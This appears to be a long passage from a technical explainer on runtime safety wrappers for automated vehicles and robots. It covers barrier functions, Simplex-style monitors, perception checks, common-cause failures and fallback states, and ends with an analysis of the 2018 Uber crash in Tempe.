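Engineers can do some of the work in advance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) divides the options for Simplex into three groups. Formulas prepared beforehand take the least computation to check, but they are too cautious if the mathematics behind them is. A fixed safe region, like the one for the pendulum, is also quick to check but can be much smaller than the true one. The third option is to prove safety anew while the system runs, which adds that computation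 to the control loop.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula h(x) that measures how much room a state x has left before it becomes unsafe. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) uses such a formula to define the safe set as all states where h(x) is zero or more. To keep the car in that set, the filter also limits how fast h may shrink. In a common form, the condition is

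dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. When plenty of room is left, the car may use it up quickly. As h approaches zero, so does the permitted rate, and at h = 0 the room may not shrink at all.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, let D be the distance, v the speed and b the assured braking. Leaving out the delay, the room left is

h = D − v²/(2b).

If the car accelerates at w, with braking counted as negative, then D shrinks at the rate v and the braking distance grows at the rate vw/b. The condition works out to

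w ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

The table compares this limit with what a filter that switches to full fallback braking would do, for a car at 20 m/s with b = 4 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second. The car needs 50 metres to stop from that speed. Each row assumes the car is still travelling at 20 m/s at that row's distance.

| Distance to obstacle | Limit from the barrier function | Switching filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | accelerate at no more than 1 m/s² | no intervention |
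| 90 m | no acceleration | no intervention |
| 70 m | brake at 2 m/s² or harder | no intervention |
| 50 m | brake at 4 m/s² or harder | brake at 4 m/s² |

The limit never requires braking harder than 4 m/s² while h is zero or more, so the car can always comply. This works because h includes the braking distance. If a designer used only the distance to the obstacle, h = D, the formula would show when the car had crashed but not the earlier point at which it could no longer stop. Barrier functions therefore depend on the car's braking ability, just as the switching rule does.

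### Switching or correcting

A switching filter discards the main controller's command and uses the fallback's instead. With a barrier function, the wrapper can make the smallest change that satisfies the condition. In mathematical terms, it chooses the command u that minimises

(u − u_des)²

among all commands the condition permits. Problems of this kind are called quadratic programs, and computers can solve small ones quickly. If the only choice is how hard to brake, the solution is simple. The wrapper passes on the requested acceleration if it is below the limit and otherwise sends the limit itself. It works like an authority limit whose cap changes with the situation.

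*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) compares both methods on a point that accelerates or decelerates along a line, a simplified model of a car on a straight road. The main controller commands full acceleration throughout. The switching filters change abruptly to full deceleration, while the correcting filters intervene more gradually and stay slightly further from the boundary. In one of the switching runs, the backup trajectory crossed the safety limit. The paper suggests adding a buffer and switching earlier, which restricts the main controller more.

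Correction suits cases where the main controller is nearly right. If it follows a curve well but drives slightly too fast, the wrapper can slow the car a little and leave the steering alone. But when the wrapper can adjust both steering and braking, the smallest correction might be a slight swerve that other drivers do not expect. Switching is easier to justify when the main controller has clearly failed, since there is little point in staying close to a command that makes no sense.

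Correction also has technical drawbacks. The wrapper needs an accurate model of how the car responds to each command, and it has to compute the correction on time in every control period. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* cites chattering, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands, as a weakness of safety filters, and recommends Simplex where computing power is scarce.

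### A rover in a corridor

Nesti and colleagues also built a wrapper for a small four-wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. The rover had to drive through about 20 metres of laboratory corridor, with a left and a right turn, and avoid the walls and a few obstacles. A neural network trained in simulation chose its direction and its speed, which was normally no more than 1 m/s.

One computer ran the network and the wrapper in separate partitions, and only the network's partition had internet access. Only the wrapper could send commands to the motors. It used a laser scanner rather than the camera, because the scanner measures distance directly and its data can be interpreted without learned software. The wrapper reduced up to 300,000 laser points to three distances, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to each side.

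These distances determined which of three safety zones applied. The wrapper capped the speed at 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person confirmed that it could continue. The team set the zones by experiment because wheel slip on the smooth floor made braking hard to model.

To test the forward zones, they replaced the network's output with a constant command close to top speed and pointed the rover at a wall or obstacle. The wrapper slowed it in steps and stopped it before it hit anything. In another test, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The wrapper triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scanner cycle. At top speed, the rover would travel 30 centimetres in that time.

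The last test simulated an attack on the network's partition that doubled every speed command, so the network could request 2 m/s. The rover weaved more than usual and repeatedly came close enough to the walls for the wrapper to limit its speed. It still reached the end of the corridor without a collision or a safety stop.

The corridor was only about two metres wide, so side zones sized for top speed would have caused many unnecessary stops. Nesti and colleagues made them smaller, partly because the network never asked for more than 1 m/s. The boundary therefore depends on the main controller keeping to that limit, which the simulated attack removed. Doubling the speed did no damage in the run they describe, but they report no test of the side zones at 3 m/s. The wrapper could have capped all speed requests at 1 m/s itself, so that the assumption held whatever happened to the network.

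The team saw no false stops and no missed obstacles, but they do not report how many runs they made, so readers cannot estimate an error rate. The rover is therefore better evidence that such a wrapper can be built on one small computer than of its reliability.

### A tenth-scale racing car

In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues ran far more trials, using the F1/10, a model racing car one tenth the size of a real one. They trained four controllers to steer it around a track. One used camera images, and the other three used distances measured by laser. Two learned by imitating a conventional controller, and two by trial and error with a reward for progress. None had trained with obstacles on the track. Separate software kept the speed constant at 0.5, 1 or 1.5 m/s while the learned controller steered.

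Twenty times a second, the monitor computed where the car could be over the next second if it held its current steering and throttle commands. It represented the possible states as a chain of boxes and checked whether any box touched a wall or a traffic cone. It had 25 milliseconds for each check, so it began with coarse steps and, while time remained, repeated the calculation with steps half as long. This made the boxes fit more tightly and removed some false alarms. If a box still touched an obstacle, a simple program that steers towards open gaps took over. The learned controller regained control only after its proposed commands passed 25 checks in a row, which took 1.25 seconds.

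For the simulator runs with obstacles, the team placed six cones at random and gave the monitor their positions, so the study did not test perception. Of 1,440 runs of up to a minute each, 93 (6.5%) ended in a collision. Musau and colleagues describe this as a 93.5% success rate in preventing unsafe behaviour. But they do not say how many runs would have ended in a crash without the wrapper, so the figure does not show what share of crashes it prevented.

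Fifty-three of the collisions, more than half, happened at 1.5 m/s with the two imitation-trained controllers. The team had based the one-second horizon on the time the physical car needed to stop, but the simulator modelled friction differently, so a longer horizon was needed in simulation. These collisions disappeared when the team extended it. The monitor had been handing over too late for the fallback to prevent a collision, which the switching rule is meant to avoid.

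The wrapper could not guarantee safety even with the right horizon. The reachability calculation comes with a proof, but nobody had verified the gap-following program, so the car could enter a state from which every path led to a crash.

The table shows the average share of the time for which each learned controller was in charge in the simulated runs with cones.

| Learned controller | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
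|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, imitation | 78% | 54% | 38% |
| Laser, imitation | 83% | 61% | 33% |
| Laser, trial and error (neural network) | 43% | 13% | 9% |
| Laser, trial and error (linear formula) | 67% | 46% | 27% |

At higher speeds, the car covers more ground within the one-second horizon, so the boxes reach an obstacle more often. The neural network trained by trial and error had learned to lap as fast as possible and took corners aggressively, so the fallback was driving most of the time. All four controllers had the same boundary, but the benefit of using a learned controller varied greatly.

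Musau and colleagues then ran the physical car 80 times at 0.5 and 1 m/s, on a track without cones, and recorded no collisions. If we apply the formula for failure-free miles to these runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below about 3.7% per run. The simple fallback also did most of the driving, since the learned controllers were in charge for only 9 to 26% of the time on average, depending on the controller and settings.

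The learned controllers performed poorly when moved from simulation to the real world, but Musau and colleagues give the main difficulty as the size of the track, most of which was less than a metre wide. The monitor assumed that the steering would stay fixed, and a car doing 1 m/s travels a metre in a second, so the monitor often predicted a collision with the wall even if the controller was about to steer away. To avoid these false interventions, the monitor would have to predict how the controller will steer as the car moves. For the camera-based network, that would mean generating the images the network will receive, and the monitor's decision would again depend on a network that nobody can fully specify.

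## How the wrapper perceives the road

Every rule for taking over depends on the positions and speeds of the things around the car, which a car on the road has to measure. A distance rule is only as accurate as the measured distance. For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s whose fallback brakes at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay needs 91 metres to stop. If its sensors overestimate distances by 10%, the wrapper takes over only 82 metres from a stationary obstacle, and the car hits it at about 29 km/h.

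Missing an object, placing it too far away and overestimating its speed can all make a dangerous situation look safe, so *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) puts them in one class of error. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) tested simple plausibility checks on the speeds that a wrapper based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) would use. The checks caught intermittent errors from about 2 m/s upwards, because such errors imply impossible accelerations, but they reliably caught constant errors only above 6 m/s. If the lead car in the RSS example is doing 20 m/s but the sensors constantly report 26, the required gap falls from 72 metres to 55.

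*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that a car can overlook an object 50 metres off the side of the road without driving any less safely. The monitor must still detect everything the car might hit, and carmakers turned to machine learning for this task. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that a controller proved safe with perfect perception loses that guarantee when a neural network supplies its input.

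Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that a monitor with its own perception cannot be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions all at once. To ignore snowflakes, for example, a simple monitor could brake only when more than 10% of its laser points are close to the car, but it would miss a motorcycle that fills less of the view. With a much lower threshold, it would brake for snowflakes on an empty road. A program that distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles could avoid both errors, but engineers would have to verify that program.

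### Perception Simplex

Engineers can give the monitor an easier perception task than the main controller's. To drive through traffic, the main controller has to tell a cyclist from a bin and predict what each will do. The monitor only needs to know where solid objects are so that the car can avoid hitting them. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) argues formally that a path that avoids the whole region occupied by obstacles avoids each of them, whatever they are. An obstacle's height matters only if the car might pass underneath. Underestimating the distance to an obstacle slows the car down but does not cause a collision with that obstacle. Overestimating the distance is dangerous, so engineers need a firm bound on the error and have to allow for it in the stopping distance.

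The same team, Bansal, Kim and colleagues, built a wrapper on this idea in *Perception Simplex* (2022). They focused on missed obstacles after reviewing four fatal crashes involving automated control. In three, the system had not detected a lorry, a trailer or a crash cushion in its path. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person.

The main controller is Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that uses neural networks. The monitor runs an older, hand-written algorithm on data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. It works as follows:

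1. A vertical stack of beams sweeps around the car. The lowest beam should hit the road before it reaches any obstacle.
2. For each pair of neighbouring points in a column, the program calculates the slope of the line between them. The slope is near zero on a flat road and near 90 degrees on the back of a van.
3. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair to the next, the program marks an obstacle.
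4. The monitor compares these obstacles with the main controller's list. If one is missing and the car could hit it within the time it needs to stop, the fallback brakes.

Since the detection of obstacles is plain geometry, engineers can calculate in advance which ones it must find. An obstacle at distance x is certain to register if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Once someone has decided the smallest height that matters, this gives a guaranteed detection distance, and from that a maximum safe speed:

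v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Here D is the distance available for stopping, a is the car's braking and L is the delay. For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, about the height of a saloon car's rear in the simulation, Bansal and colleagues calculate a limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres.

They assumed a delay of 10 milliseconds, which is optimistic because detection alone took up to 38 milliseconds in their measurements. The comparison took up to another 10, and brakes also need time to build up pressure. The table applies their formula to less favourable conditions. The last row uses their rule of thumb that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth, here from 100 metres to 10.

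| Conditions | Braking | Delay | Safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the simulation | 7.5 m/s² | 0.01 s | 64 km/h |
| Slower response | 7.5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 52 km/h |
| Slower response, wet road | 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 40 km/h |
| Slower response, wet road, haze | 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 26 km/h |

In dense fog, the same rule gives a range of one metre. The lowest beam in the simulation reaches the road 3.9 metres away, beyond that range, so the guarantee no longer applies at any speed.

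The team ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and from distances of 10 to 100 metres. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the main controller's list. Below the calculated speed limit, the wrapper did as well as braking from the first moment, so the only collisions were those that braking could not have prevented. Above the limit, there were more collisions with the wrapper than with immediate braking.

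They also tested the detector on real lidar data from 16 clear-weather scenes published by Waymo, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 detections, and the team inspected the other 163 by hand. They concluded that 153 had inaccurate labels and that in the other ten the detector had split one vehicle into two, so it had missed no obstacles. If the 7,565 successes were independent, the formula for failure-free miles would put the miss rate below about 0.04% with 95% confidence. But successive frames show many of the same objects, so the evidence is weaker.

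The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a child running into the road, although the wrapper may still brake and reduce the impact. It also excludes very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces and objects too narrow to catch a beam (under about 17 centimetres at 75 metres). The fallback can only brake, and only for obstacles the main controller has missed. If a deer jumps out and the main controller fails to detect it, the wrapper brakes. Once the main controller detects the deer, the wrapper releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. It does this because hitting the deer may be safer than swerving into another vehicle, and the wrapper cannot compare the two.

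### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues at MIT, the Toyota Research Institute and the Federal University of Minas Gerais require the main controller to supply evidence that its proposed action is safe. The monitor only checks that evidence, so it doesn't need its own perception. Like Sha's sorting example, the approach relies on the difference between finding an answer and checking it. The main controller can use any neural network to find the evidence, as long as a short program can check it.

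The evidence takes the form of a certificate. To continue in its lane, the main controller submits a set of lidar points that together show the lane is clear up to the car's stopping distance. In a full design, the lidar signs each reading cryptographically, so the main controller can choose which points to submit but cannot invent or alter them. The monitor makes three checks:

- **Distance:** every point lies at or beyond the stopping distance.
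- **Spread:** the points extend across the whole width of the lane and from the bottom to the top of the space the car needs.
- **Density:** no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set size.

Suppose the largest permitted gap is 20 centimetres sideways and 30 centimetres vertically, and a box half a metre wide and high stands in the lane within the stopping distance. Some of the beams needed to fill the lane will hit the box and return a short distance. If the main controller submits those points, the distance check fails. If it leaves them out, there is a hole at least half a metre wide, and the density check fails. A single snowflake blocks only one beam, so the main controller can leave that point out without creating too large a gap. It can therefore use complicated, unverified software to filter out snow.

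The team proved by hand that the checking code implements these rules. They also used an automated theorem prover to confirm that any obstacle larger than the permitted gap must contain a point, for lines of up to about 100 points. The checker has 32 lines of code, and the software that prepares the certificate has 2,162. All but 98 of the latter belong to two general-purpose libraries, so the difference is better evidence that the checker needs little code than that the filter is complicated.

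The team tested the design on a tenth-scale car. When they dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, the monitor accepted the certificate and the car could continue. They then altered the main controller so that it wrongly discarded points on plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The monitor rejected the certificate because the discarded points left gaps. The team does not report the number of runs or an error rate, and the car did not use signed readings. In a separate timing test, signing and verifying 100 points with a shared secret key took 1.4 milliseconds, so speed should not be an obstacle.

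A certificate can be valid even if there is a tall, thin pole in the road, because the proof rules out only obstacles that exceed both the permitted width and the permitted height. The checker also treats a paper bag like a rock of the same size. If snow is so heavy that too few beams get through, or if a bug prevents the main controller from assembling good evidence, the wrapper intervenes even though the road may be clear. The certificate describes only one moment, so it does not show that a pedestrian on the pavement will stay there while the car covers its stopping distance.

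Jackson and colleagues also designed a certificate for lane markings. The main controller submits a camera image and two curves, and the monitor checks that the curves are parallel, the right distance apart and in line with bright edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, the monitor caught several wrong lane detections, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. The monitor also rejected correct detections when the paint had faded or other cars hid it. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, in which a car at 25 m/s travels 4.5 metres.

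They consider this certificate less trustworthy than the lidar one. A lidar reading is direct physical evidence that nothing solid stands between the sensor and the point of reflection, whereas a painted line marks a lane only by social convention. A band of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane marking in a camera image. Another version uses lidar to check that the lines lie on the ground, but it has to rely on the main controller's estimate of where the ground is.

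### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex brakes too often because its monitor has no information about lanes. A parked car close to the edge of the next lane can trigger an emergency stop. The main controller detects lanes, but its outputs are unproved, and safety engineers normally keep such outputs out of a monitor because a fault could then spread to the component meant to catch it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) works out when a monitor may use them anyway.

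They draw the driving software as a graph, with an arrow from one function to another if a fault in the first can affect the second. The graph has no loops. What the monitor may use depends on how an output relates to the learned obstacle detector it is supervising:

- **Independent outputs are allowed.** No chain of arrows leads from the function to the obstacle detector or back. Lane detection is the team's example.
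- **Upstream outputs are prohibited.** If a preprocessing step feeds the obstacle detector, an error in that step could make the detector miss an obstacle and disable the monitor at the same time.
- **Downstream outputs are excluded.** The planner uses the detected obstacles, so feeding its output back to the monitor could create a loop, which the analysis does not cover.

When the wrapper has lane information, it brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores those further away.

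Perception Simplex's guarantee still holds because it only covered cases where the learned obstacle detector fails and everything else works, including the brakes and the lane detector. A car that misjudges its lane can drift into oncoming traffic even with a perfect obstacle monitor. As long as lane detection is correct, the new monitor receives correct lane information and still stops the car for an obstacle in the lane that the detector missed.

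Neither Perception Simplex nor Synergistic Simplex gives a guarantee if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, but Synergistic Simplex is riskier in that case. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error alone causes unsafe driving, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does so without a monitor, and f₃ the chance that the lane error also causes a monitor error. The risk is f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex. If f₁ is 20% and the other two are 50%, the risk rises from 20% to 40%, compared with 60% for a car without a wrapper. Bansal and colleagues describe the increase as marginal, but whether it is depends on these three values and on how often the two detectors fail together.

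The paper's definition of independence does not rule out shared errors. Two functions count as independent if neither feeds the other, even if both depend on the same earlier step. In the experiment, lane and obstacle detections came from TransFuser++, a single end-to-end model that processes camera and lidar data. An error in the part of the network they share could affect both. The rules bar the monitor from using that part directly, but the error can still reach the monitor through the lane detector.

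The team made 60 runs in a driving simulator, in clear daylight and without traffic. They made the main controller ignore a parked obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the main controller alone crashed in all ten runs, while both wrappers prevented every collision. With the obstacle in the next lane, the car never crashed, but Perception Simplex completed the route in only one of ten runs, while Synergistic Simplex completed it in seven.

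In the second design, the monitor can also tell the main controller the position of an obstacle it missed and let it plan again. The monitor then brakes only if the new plan fails the check. TransFuser++ cannot accept this input, so the team tested the approach with different planning software, which completed 29 of 39 runs past an obstacle in its lane.

In the experiments, all obstacles were stationary, all sensors worked and lane detection was assumed to be correct. The results show fewer false interventions, but the experiments did not test the case in which using learned lane information adds risk.

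### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is one in which a single event or flaw disables both the main controller and the monitor. If the main controller misses an obstacle with probability p and the monitor with probability q, the chance that both miss it is

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)),

where r is the correlation between their errors. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000 and r is zero, both miss one in a million. If r is 0.6, both miss about 600 in a million, and the monitor catches only 40% of the main controller's misses.

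An error correlation of 0.6 is realistic for some neural networks. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…?*, trained networks with separate data, different architectures and different starting weights on simple image-recognition tasks. Even the most diverse networks had error correlations close to 0.60. Training them to make different mistakes could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving them different views of the same object, to simulate different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not enough to treat the networks as independent. Because the tasks were so simple, the exact figure may not apply to road scenes.

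Ordinary software has the same problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested separately written versions of a program and found that they did not fail independently. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that independence is a property of a pair of components, so a monitor may be independent of one main controller but correlated with another. A carmaker that replaces its main controller therefore cannot assume that its old measurements of independence still hold.

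*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) shows how independent sensor errors can reduce the testing needed for a safety case. It describes the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss none, one and two pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the small sample, the paper estimates their miss rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the errors are independent, the combined system fails about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Supporting the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops.

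The first analysis assumes that the sensors fail independently, and a rare common cause would invalidate its result. Suppose some condition blinds all three sensors in one encounter out of 10,000. The failure rate would then be about ten times higher, at 11 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 encounters would have only a 10% chance of including that condition. Engineers who want to confirm independence by testing alone therefore need much of the data that the redundant design was meant to spare them from collecting.

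### Shared sensors, training data, rain and gestures

If the monitor has its own lidar, a dirty camera lens won't disable both the monitor and the main controller, but the two may still share calibration data, which record each sensor's position and direction. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a calibration fault can distort the combined picture while each sensor appears healthy. If the lidar and camera are misaligned by one degree, an object 80 metres away shifts by 1.4 metres relative to the lane markings. A pedestrian half a metre from the middle of a 3.6-metre lane could then appear to be outside it, and the wrapper in Synergistic Simplex would release the accelerator instead of braking.

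Two networks can also fail together because they share training data. If both were trained on people in casual or business clothes, both may fail to recognise a construction worker. The geometric detector in Perception Simplex has no training data, so clothing makes little difference to it. A person lying on the road, 30 centimetres high, is harder to detect. The simulation's speed limit was based on a height of 75 centimetres, so the detector might find the person only when the car is too close to stop.

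Heavy rain affects cameras and lidars at the same time, but not always in the same way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a camera may miss objects in bad weather, while a lidar may report ghost objects because raindrops reflect its beams. A ghost object makes the wrapper brake unnecessarily. Rain also weakens the lidar's beams and can make it miss objects too. Because rain makes the road slippery, the car needs to detect obstacles earlier just as its sensors become less able to do so. Excluding heavy rain from the operational design domain (ODD) would help more here than adding a second detector, provided that the car can measure the rain reliably.

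Some dangers have no shape that a simple monitor could detect. Suppose a police officer at the roadside holds up a hand although the traffic light is green, because a fire engine is about to cross. The car should stop, even though its lane is empty and all the equipment works. The geometric detector finds nothing in the car's path, a lidar certificate for driving on would pass all three checks, and the lane information correctly places the officer outside the lane.

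To catch a main controller that misreads the gesture, the monitor would also have to interpret gestures, which would almost certainly require machine learning. Such a check is possible, since Waymo's validation layer also uses AI, but engineers then have to assure a second learned component and show that it does not make the same mistakes as the first. A monitor without a learned component can respond only when the fire engine enters the road, and only if it handles moving vehicles. By then the car has less room to stop than it would have had at the officer's signal. At 50 km/h with a half-second delay, it needs 20 metres to stop when braking at 7.5 m/s² on a dry road, and 31 metres at 4 m/s² on a wet one.

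## What happens when the wrapper takes over

When the monitor rejects the main controller's plan, the fallback has to bring the car into a safe state, one where it can stay without endangering anyone. Many machines have an obvious safe state. A bench saw is safe once the power is off, and the laboratory rover could wait in its corridor. A car on a public road has no such state, because the traffic around it keeps moving.

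Suppose the fallback stops a car in a motorway lane just past a bend, where drivers behind first see it from 100 metres away. A driver travelling at 108 km/h who reacts after two seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 135 metres to stop, and so hits the car at about 74 km/h. Stopping on a level crossing or in front of a fire station creates other dangers. The fallback therefore needs perception to choose where to stop, but a perception failure may be what triggered it.

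Regulators call the target state a minimal risk condition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines it as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that despite the name, the risk need not be minimal. A car stopped in the fast lane at night can meet the definition, since it is less likely to crash than one that keeps driving without working sensors.

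Draft UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. In April 2026, SAE noted that the text did not define an unsafe place or require manufacturers to report a car that reached this condition in one (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). In June, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulation counts as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organisations object (United Nations, 2026).

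### From a warning to remote help

The simplest fallback is to warn the driver. The car needs only an alarm and working controls, but someone has to be in the driver's seat and able to respond. Responding can take from under a second to ten seconds or more. Because the driver may not respond at all, a warning needs another fallback behind it. UN rules for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function, require the car to be able to stop by itself in that case.

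Braking to a stop in lane does not require a driver. From 108 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and 113 metres to stop. The brakes must work throughout, and so must the steering, in case the road bends. The fallback must therefore be able to follow the lane, using either its own sensors or a path that the monitor accepted before the failure.

Pulling over takes the car out of traffic, but it requires sensors that cover the side and rear, and reliable information about where there is room to stop. If the car has to cross two lanes at 108 km/h, taking five seconds for each, and then brakes to a stop at 4 m/s², the manoeuvre takes 17.5 seconds and more than 400 metres.

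In a degraded mode, the car keeps driving under tighter limits, perhaps for hours. Lower speed makes up for some lost ability. On a wet road, with a half-second delay before braking, a car needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 13 from 30 km/h. The car also has to assess correctly what it can still do, which is difficult. The table lists the five degraded states used by Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, from an investigation report it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

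| State | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something harmless that needs servicing | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | Part of a safety system, with enough ability left to drive | Completes its trip under stricter limits if needed, then returns to the depot |
| 3 | Enough to put normal driving at risk | Pulls over and switches on its hazard lights |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Slows gradually on a secondary system, steering clear of places such as junctions |
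| 5 | The whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The response becomes cruder as more equipment fails. But these states respond only to malfunctions, so a misread scene may trigger none of them. Aslam and colleagues propose a similar sequence for perception. In their design, a simpler system takes over in unfamiliar scenes. It groups laser points and fits fixed shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. A person lying in the road, as in their car park test, may not fit a cylinder sized for someone standing.

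Remote staff can interpret scenes that the software cannot if they have a data link, camera images and time to understand them. Koopman reports that in a 2023 crash in San Francisco, Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers 69 metres in that time, so it has to reach a stable state without them. The European Commission lets remote staff request a stop, confirm a manoeuvre while the car is stationary, or ask a stopped car to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, but they may not drive it. The design by Aslam and colleagues does include remote driving for severe cases, which makes the car's safety depend on the delay and reliability of the link.

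### The driver as fallback

Attentive drivers typically respond in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to hazards they expect, and in 2 to 3 seconds to unexpected ones at night, according to Exponent's analysis of the San Francisco crash, which draws on earlier research and forms part of Cruise's filing. Drivers whose attention has drifted may need the 10 seconds that NHTSA's analysts cited. A takeover request can therefore deal with a problem that the car detects well in advance, such as the end of its mapped area. If the car misses an obstacle, nothing triggers a request, so the driver has to be watching already.

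In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) analyses video of the operator, whose job was to supervise the car and take over in an emergency. In the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

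The driver could respond when prompted. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But in the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final look began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds. A UN rule for Level 2 systems allows a car to wait 5 seconds before its first inattention warning. If the car had waited that long, the warning would have sounded about when she looked up anyway.

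She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB regards her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Supervision therefore weakens as the AI improves. Suppose an early system makes a dangerous error every 10 hours and its driver catches 99% of them, so one gets through every 1,000 hours. Engineers then make errors ten times rarer, but the driver, who now sees one only every 100 hours, catches 90%, so one still gets through every 1,000 hours. These catch rates are invented, and real drivers may do better or worse, but a carmaker that measures only the AI's error rate would report a tenfold improvement regardless.

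Uber had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 72 km/h at night when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road away from any crosswalk. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing there. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement and started predicting her path from scratch. For most of the approach, it treated her as standing still or moving along the next lane.

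The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to then suppress braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. The system did not alert her when that second began. Uber said it had added the delay because it feared that false alarms could set off extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

After that second, the software calculated whether it could still avoid the collision without braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It could not, and in that case the design did not allow full braking just to soften the impact. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

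When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and doing 70 km/h. Without the one-second wait, but with both braking limits in place, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h, because the braking force would have built up too slowly. Without the limit on build-up, braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 30 km/h. At 9 m/s², which Tempe police found the car capable of on that road, it could have stopped just short of her. These figures leave out the delay of the brakes themselves, but they show how an authority limit meant to prevent violent manoeuvres can disable the fallback.

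The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no rule for deciding between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

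The brake unit needed a rule for choosing between two braking commands, such as applying the harder one. Uber instead switched off the factory system, which left the operator as the only fallback. Its suppression design then gave her no warning during the second in which she was supposed to act. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

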